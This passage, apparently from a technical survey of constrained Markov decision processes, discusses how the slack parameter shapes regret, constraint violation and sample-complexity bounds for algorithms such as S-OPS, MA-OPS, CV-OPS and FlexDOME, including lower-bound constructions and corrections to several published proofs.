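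The difficulty remains when the slack is positive but small. Suppose the two actions have expected costs $1/2-\zeta$ and $1/2+3\zeta$, again in an unknown order. Playing each half the time exceeds the limit by $\zeta$, and no policy satisfies the limit under both labellings. The learner's first policy is therefore unsafe under at least one of them, so safety in every episode requires some prior knowledge of a safe policy. Telling the labellings apart also takes on the order of $1/\zeta^2$ episodes. Repeating the calculation for small $\zeta$ gives an expected strong violation of at least $1/(256\zeta)$ under one of the labellings, once the run is longer than $1/(64\zeta^2)$ episodes. This bound is not a published theorem, but it shows that even a violation bound that is constant in the number of episodes must grow as the slack shrinks.

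### Less violation means more regret

Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, proved that the regret bound must also depend on the slack $\zeta$ when violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$. They use two problems, each with one state and one constraint. If an algorithm's strong violation is $o(\sqrt K)$ in the first problem with high probability, its regret in the second is at least of order $\sqrt K/\zeta$ with constant probability.

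Both problems have a fast action with reward 1/2 and a safe action with reward 0, and the cost limit is again 1/2. The safe action has expected cost $1/2-\zeta$. The fast action has expected cost $1/2+\epsilon$ in the first problem and exactly $1/2$ in the second, with $\epsilon=\sqrt2/(4\sqrt K)$. The best policy in the second problem always plays the fast action, but the learner cannot reliably tell the two problems apart in $K$ episodes.

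Let $Q$ be the sum over episodes of the probability of playing safe. In the first problem, strong violation $C$ is at least $\epsilon K-(\epsilon+\zeta)Q$, so

$$Q\;\ge\;\frac{\epsilon K-C}{\epsilon+\zeta}.$$

A learner that keeps $C$ small must play safe this often in the first problem. With constant probability, it plays safe just as often in the second, where each unit of $Q$ adds 1/2 to the regret. The published proof uses a divergence of $\epsilon^2$ per episode, but the divergence for these costs is about $2\epsilon^2$. This correction lowers the probability in the theorem from 3/4 to about 0.65, and a slightly smaller $\epsilon$ would restore the 3/4.

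The table shows the result for 10,000 episodes and no violation at all:

| Slack $\zeta$ | Share of safe play required | Regret in the second problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.4% | 171 |
| 0.01 | 26% | 1,306 |
| 0.001 | 78% | 3,898 |
| 0 | 100% | 5,000 |

The theorem does not cover the last two rows because it requires $\zeta\ge\epsilon$, but the same calculation applies to them. A learner that always plays fast has no regret in either problem, and its total violation in the first is only about 35 at any slack. OptCMDP can have a regret bound without $1/\zeta$ because it accepts violation of order $\sqrt K$.

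The factor $1/\zeta$ reflects a steep trade-off between reward and cost. In these problems, replacing the safe action with the fast one gains 1/2 in reward for about $\zeta$ in cost, so the multiplier is about $1/(2\zeta)$. The lower bound describes the worst problem with a given slack. A small safety margin can reduce the reward much less in a problem with a flatter trade-off.

### Safety in every episode

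The same paper by Stradi and colleagues gives an algorithm, S-OPS, that satisfies the constraints in every episode with high probability. The losses may be adversarial, and the learner sees losses and costs only along its path. The learner knows a strictly feasible policy and that policy's expected cost $\beta$ from the start.

S-OPS chooses a candidate policy by mirror descent over an optimistic set of plans, as WC-OPS does. It then computes a pessimistic bound $w$ on the candidate's cost. If $w$ exceeds the limit $b$, it plays the known policy with probability

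$$\frac{w-b}{w-\beta}$$

and the candidate otherwise. With a limit of 5, a known policy of cost 4 and a candidate whose cost may be as high as 7, the known policy gets probability 2/3. The expected cost is then at most $4\times2/3+7\times1/3=5$. The candidate still runs a third of the time, so the learner keeps collecting data about it.

Let $d$ be the margin by which the known policy satisfies the limits, and let $\zeta$ be the margin of the safest policy. The original regret bound was of order $\sqrt K/d^2$ for $d\le1$, while the lower bound was of order $\sqrt K/\zeta$. The gap could be large, because $d$ may be much smaller than $\zeta$.

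*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, a follow-up from October 2026, closes this gap up to logarithmic factors. It first improves the analysis of S-OPS, giving a regret bound of order $\sqrt K/d$. The mixing rule makes the known policy's probability times its margin equal to the candidate's probability times its apparent excess cost. The learner therefore relies heavily on the known policy only while the candidate's cost is uncertain, and each run of the candidate reduces that uncertainty. The earlier proof bounded the errors without this weighting, which added another factor of $1/d$.

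The second step is a new algorithm, MA-OPS, which first looks for a safer baseline. It solves an optimistic LP for the policy with the largest apparent margin, then computes a pessimistic estimate of that policy's true margin. During the search it mixes each candidate with the known policy, as S-OPS does, so every episode remains safe. It stops when the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one. The new baseline then has a margin of at least $\zeta/2$, and S-OPS takes over from there. MA-OPS does not take $\zeta$ as an input. Its regret is of order

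$$\frac{\sqrt K}\zeta+\frac1{d\zeta},$$

leaving out logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem. With $d=0.01$, $\zeta=0.1$ and a million episodes, this is 11,000, compared with 100,000 for S-OPS.

A matching lower bound holds for $0<d\le\zeta\le1/8$ and $K\ge1/(d\zeta)$, even with one state, one constraint and three actions. The first term comes from a construction like that of Stradi and colleagues. The construction for the second term has a known low-reward action with margin $d$ and two high-reward actions, and the learner doesn't know which of those two has margin $\zeta$.

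For example, if the other high-reward action exceeds the limit by $3\zeta$, a policy that is safe in both cases can give the two unknown actions a total probability of at most $d/(d+\zeta)$. Each play of an unknown action provides information of order $\zeta^2$, so an episode provides only about $d\zeta$. The learner needs on the order of $1/(d\zeta)$ episodes to identify the good action, and its regret per episode is roughly constant during that time. With the numbers above, the unknown actions get at most 9% of the probability, and the learner needs on the order of 1,000 episodes.

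### Constant violation without a known safe policy

If a strictly feasible policy exists but the learner does not know one, some violation is unavoidable, though the total can stay constant as $K$ grows. CV-OPS, the third algorithm of Stradi and colleagues, first runs two learning algorithms against each other. One chooses policies that reduce the weighted costs, and the other puts more weight on the constraint with the largest violation. Once the observed costs are clearly below the limits, CV-OPS takes the mixture of all policies so far as its safe baseline and switches to S-OPS.

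The bound on strong violation is of order $1/\zeta^4$, and the regret bound is of order $\sqrt K/\zeta^2+1/\zeta^4$ for $\zeta\le1$. Ignoring constants, $1/\zeta^4$ is smaller than $\sqrt K$ only when $K$ exceeds $1/\zeta^8$, which is 100 million episodes at a slack of 0.1. Part of this dependence on $\zeta$ comes from a loose step in the proof, which shows that the search length $t$ satisfies $\zeta t\le c\sqrt{t\ln t}$ for a constant $c$ and then replaces $\sqrt{t\ln t}$ by $t^{3/4}$. Solving the inequality directly bounds $t$ by order $1/\zeta^2$ up to logarithms.

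The search in MA-OPS seems to give an even better result if the learner runs it without a known policy and accepts the violations. The candidates' total excess over $N$ search episodes is of order $\sqrt N$, and the search stops after about $1/\zeta^2$ episodes. Strong violation would then be of order $1/\zeta$, and regret would be of order $\sqrt K/\zeta+1/\zeta^2$. The violation bound would match the lower bound from the labelling argument. The follow-up does not state this result as a theorem.

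### What slack buys in FlexDOME

CV-OPS guarantees only weak regret and solves an optimization problem over occupancy measures in every episode. FlexDOME, from *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (February 2026), instead uses the regularized primal-dual updates of Müller and colleagues. Its strong violation is constant up to logarithmic factors, its strong regret is of order $K^{5/6}$, and its last iterate converges.

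FlexDOME tightens each limit by a safety margin $\epsilon_t$ that shrinks over time. In episode $t$ the step size is $t^{-5/6}$, the regularization weight is $\tau_t=t^{-1/6}$, and the margin is of order $t^{-1/6}$ with an extra logarithmic factor. If $\Phi_t$ is the usual distance to the regularized saddle point, then after a start-up period

$$\text{reward shortfall}\;\le\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_t}+\tau_tH\ln A+\frac H\zeta\,\epsilon_t,$$

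$$\text{violation}\;\le\;\Big[H^{3/2}\sqrt{2\Phi_t}+\frac{4H}\zeta\,\tau_t-\epsilon_t\Big]_+.$$

A larger margin increases the regret bound and reduces the violation bound. Earlier methods with margins only needed the total margin to exceed the total error, which is enough for weak violation. For strong violation, the margin has to cover the error in every episode. The estimation error in $\sqrt{\Phi_t}$ shrinks like $t^{-1/6}$, so the margin cannot shrink faster, and summing the margins over $K$ episodes gives regret of order $K^{5/6}$.

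Slack enters in all three ways. The paper assumes it, the algorithm needs it to cap the multipliers at $4H/\zeta$, and the bounds contain it. To cover the regularization bias, the margin must be at least $(4H/\zeta)\,t^{-1/6}$, which puts a term of order $K^{5/6}/\zeta^2$ into the regret. The proof also requires the margin to be at most $\zeta/2$, so that the tightened problem still has slack. Together these conditions imply a start-up of at least

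$$t=\Big(\frac{8H}{\zeta^2}\Big)^6$$

episodes. With $H=5$ this is 4 billion at a slack of 1 and about $4\times10^{21}$ at a slack of 0.1. The proof allows a violation of up to $H$ in each of these episodes, so the "near-constant" bound is at least 20 billion even at a slack of 1. Ignoring other constants, a bound of order $\sqrt K$ is smaller until about $4\times10^{20}$ episodes.

According to the last-iterate theorem, after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ episodes, up to logarithms, the current policy's reward is within order $\varepsilon$ of optimal and the policy has no constraint violation. The theorem's parameter choices make the optimization error small enough for this, but not the estimation error in the paper's bound on $\Phi_t$. Making both errors small enough seems to take about $1/\varepsilon^6$ episodes, which agrees with the $t^{-1/6}$ rate behind the regret bound.

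In experiments on random CMDPs with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, FlexDOME had almost no constraint violation in any episode, while violation kept growing for an unregularized primal-dual method and for the 2024 method of Kitamura and colleagues. With fixed limits, its regret was slightly higher than that of the 2024 method. Removing the regularization brought back strong oscillations. However, the experiments used a margin $10^{-5}$ times the theoretical one to make it less conservative, so they do not test the schedule in the theorem.

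### How many samples a strictly feasible policy takes

The same difference appears when a learner only has to return one good policy at the end. For discounted problems with a simulator, Vaswani and colleagues give these sample counts, up to logarithms:

$$\text{relaxed feasibility: }\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},\qquad\text{strict feasibility: }\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}.$$

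The sample complexity rate for relaxed feasibility is the same as for an unconstrained MDP. With $\varepsilon=\zeta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, relaxed feasibility requires on the order of 100,000 samples per state-action pair, while strict feasibility requires on the order of a billion.

The ratio of 10,000 is the square of $1/((1-\gamma)\zeta)$, the crude bound on the multiplier. To guarantee that it satisfies the limit, the learner has to aim below it by a margin that covers its estimation error. Each unit of margin can reduce the reward by as much as the multiplier, so to keep the loss below $\varepsilon$, the margin and the estimation error must both be of order $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\zeta$. In the example this is 0.001 instead of 0.1, and an estimate 100 times more accurate takes 10,000 times as many samples. At the largest possible slack, $1/(1-\gamma)$, the two sample counts are equal.

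Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for strict feasibility, so no algorithm can avoid the $1/\zeta^2$ factor in general. The fast and safe actions above show why in a single-state problem. If the fast action might exceed the limit by $x$, a strictly feasible policy must choose the safe action with probability about $x/\zeta$, which reduces the reward by half that amount. Keeping the loss below $\varepsilon$ requires detecting an excess of about $2\varepsilon\zeta$, which takes on the order of $1/(\varepsilon\zeta)^2$ samples. With zero slack, no finite number of samples is enough in general, because the excess could be arbitrarily small.

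The bound is again a worst case for a given slack. If a user knew that multipliers near the limit were about 1, a margin of order $\min(\varepsilon,\zeta)$ would be enough. In the example, the same reasoning then gives about 100,000 samples per pair for strict feasibility too, ignoring constants.

The distinction between the two targets carries over to problems with multiple constraints. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, extend the method to $m$ constraints. Their bound grows by a factor of $m$ for relaxed feasibility and $m^3$ for strict feasibility. The factor of $m$ arises because the proof covers a grid of multiplier vectors, and the logarithm of the grid's size is proportional to $m$. They prove no lower bounds, so these factors may be avoidable.

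*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) studies the same two targets in linear models. For long-run average reward, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a lower bound for strict feasibility that also contains $1/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$.

### Learning without a simulator

The same gap appears without a simulator. The online bounds of Liu and colleagues are $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for relaxed feasibility and $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for strict feasibility. For $H=10$ and $\varepsilon=\zeta=0.1$, these are again 100,000 and a billion times $SA$, but counted in episodes.

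Lower bounds for learning with a simulator also apply online, because a simulator can generate whole episodes and so run any online algorithm. Liu and colleagues translate the discounted lower bound into $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ for episodic problems and conclude that their rate is optimal. Their translation is incomplete, because simulating an episode takes $H$ samples, so the discounted bound by itself would give only $H^4$. The missing factor of $H$ should come from learning separate transition probabilities at each step, as it does in ordinary MDPs.

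Their strict guarantee covers only the policy returned at the end, a mixture of the policies from all $K$ episodes. The proof shows that the weak violation over the run is at most zero, so the mixture's expected cost is within the limit. Individual policies in the mixture may still exceed the limit, possibly in many episodes.
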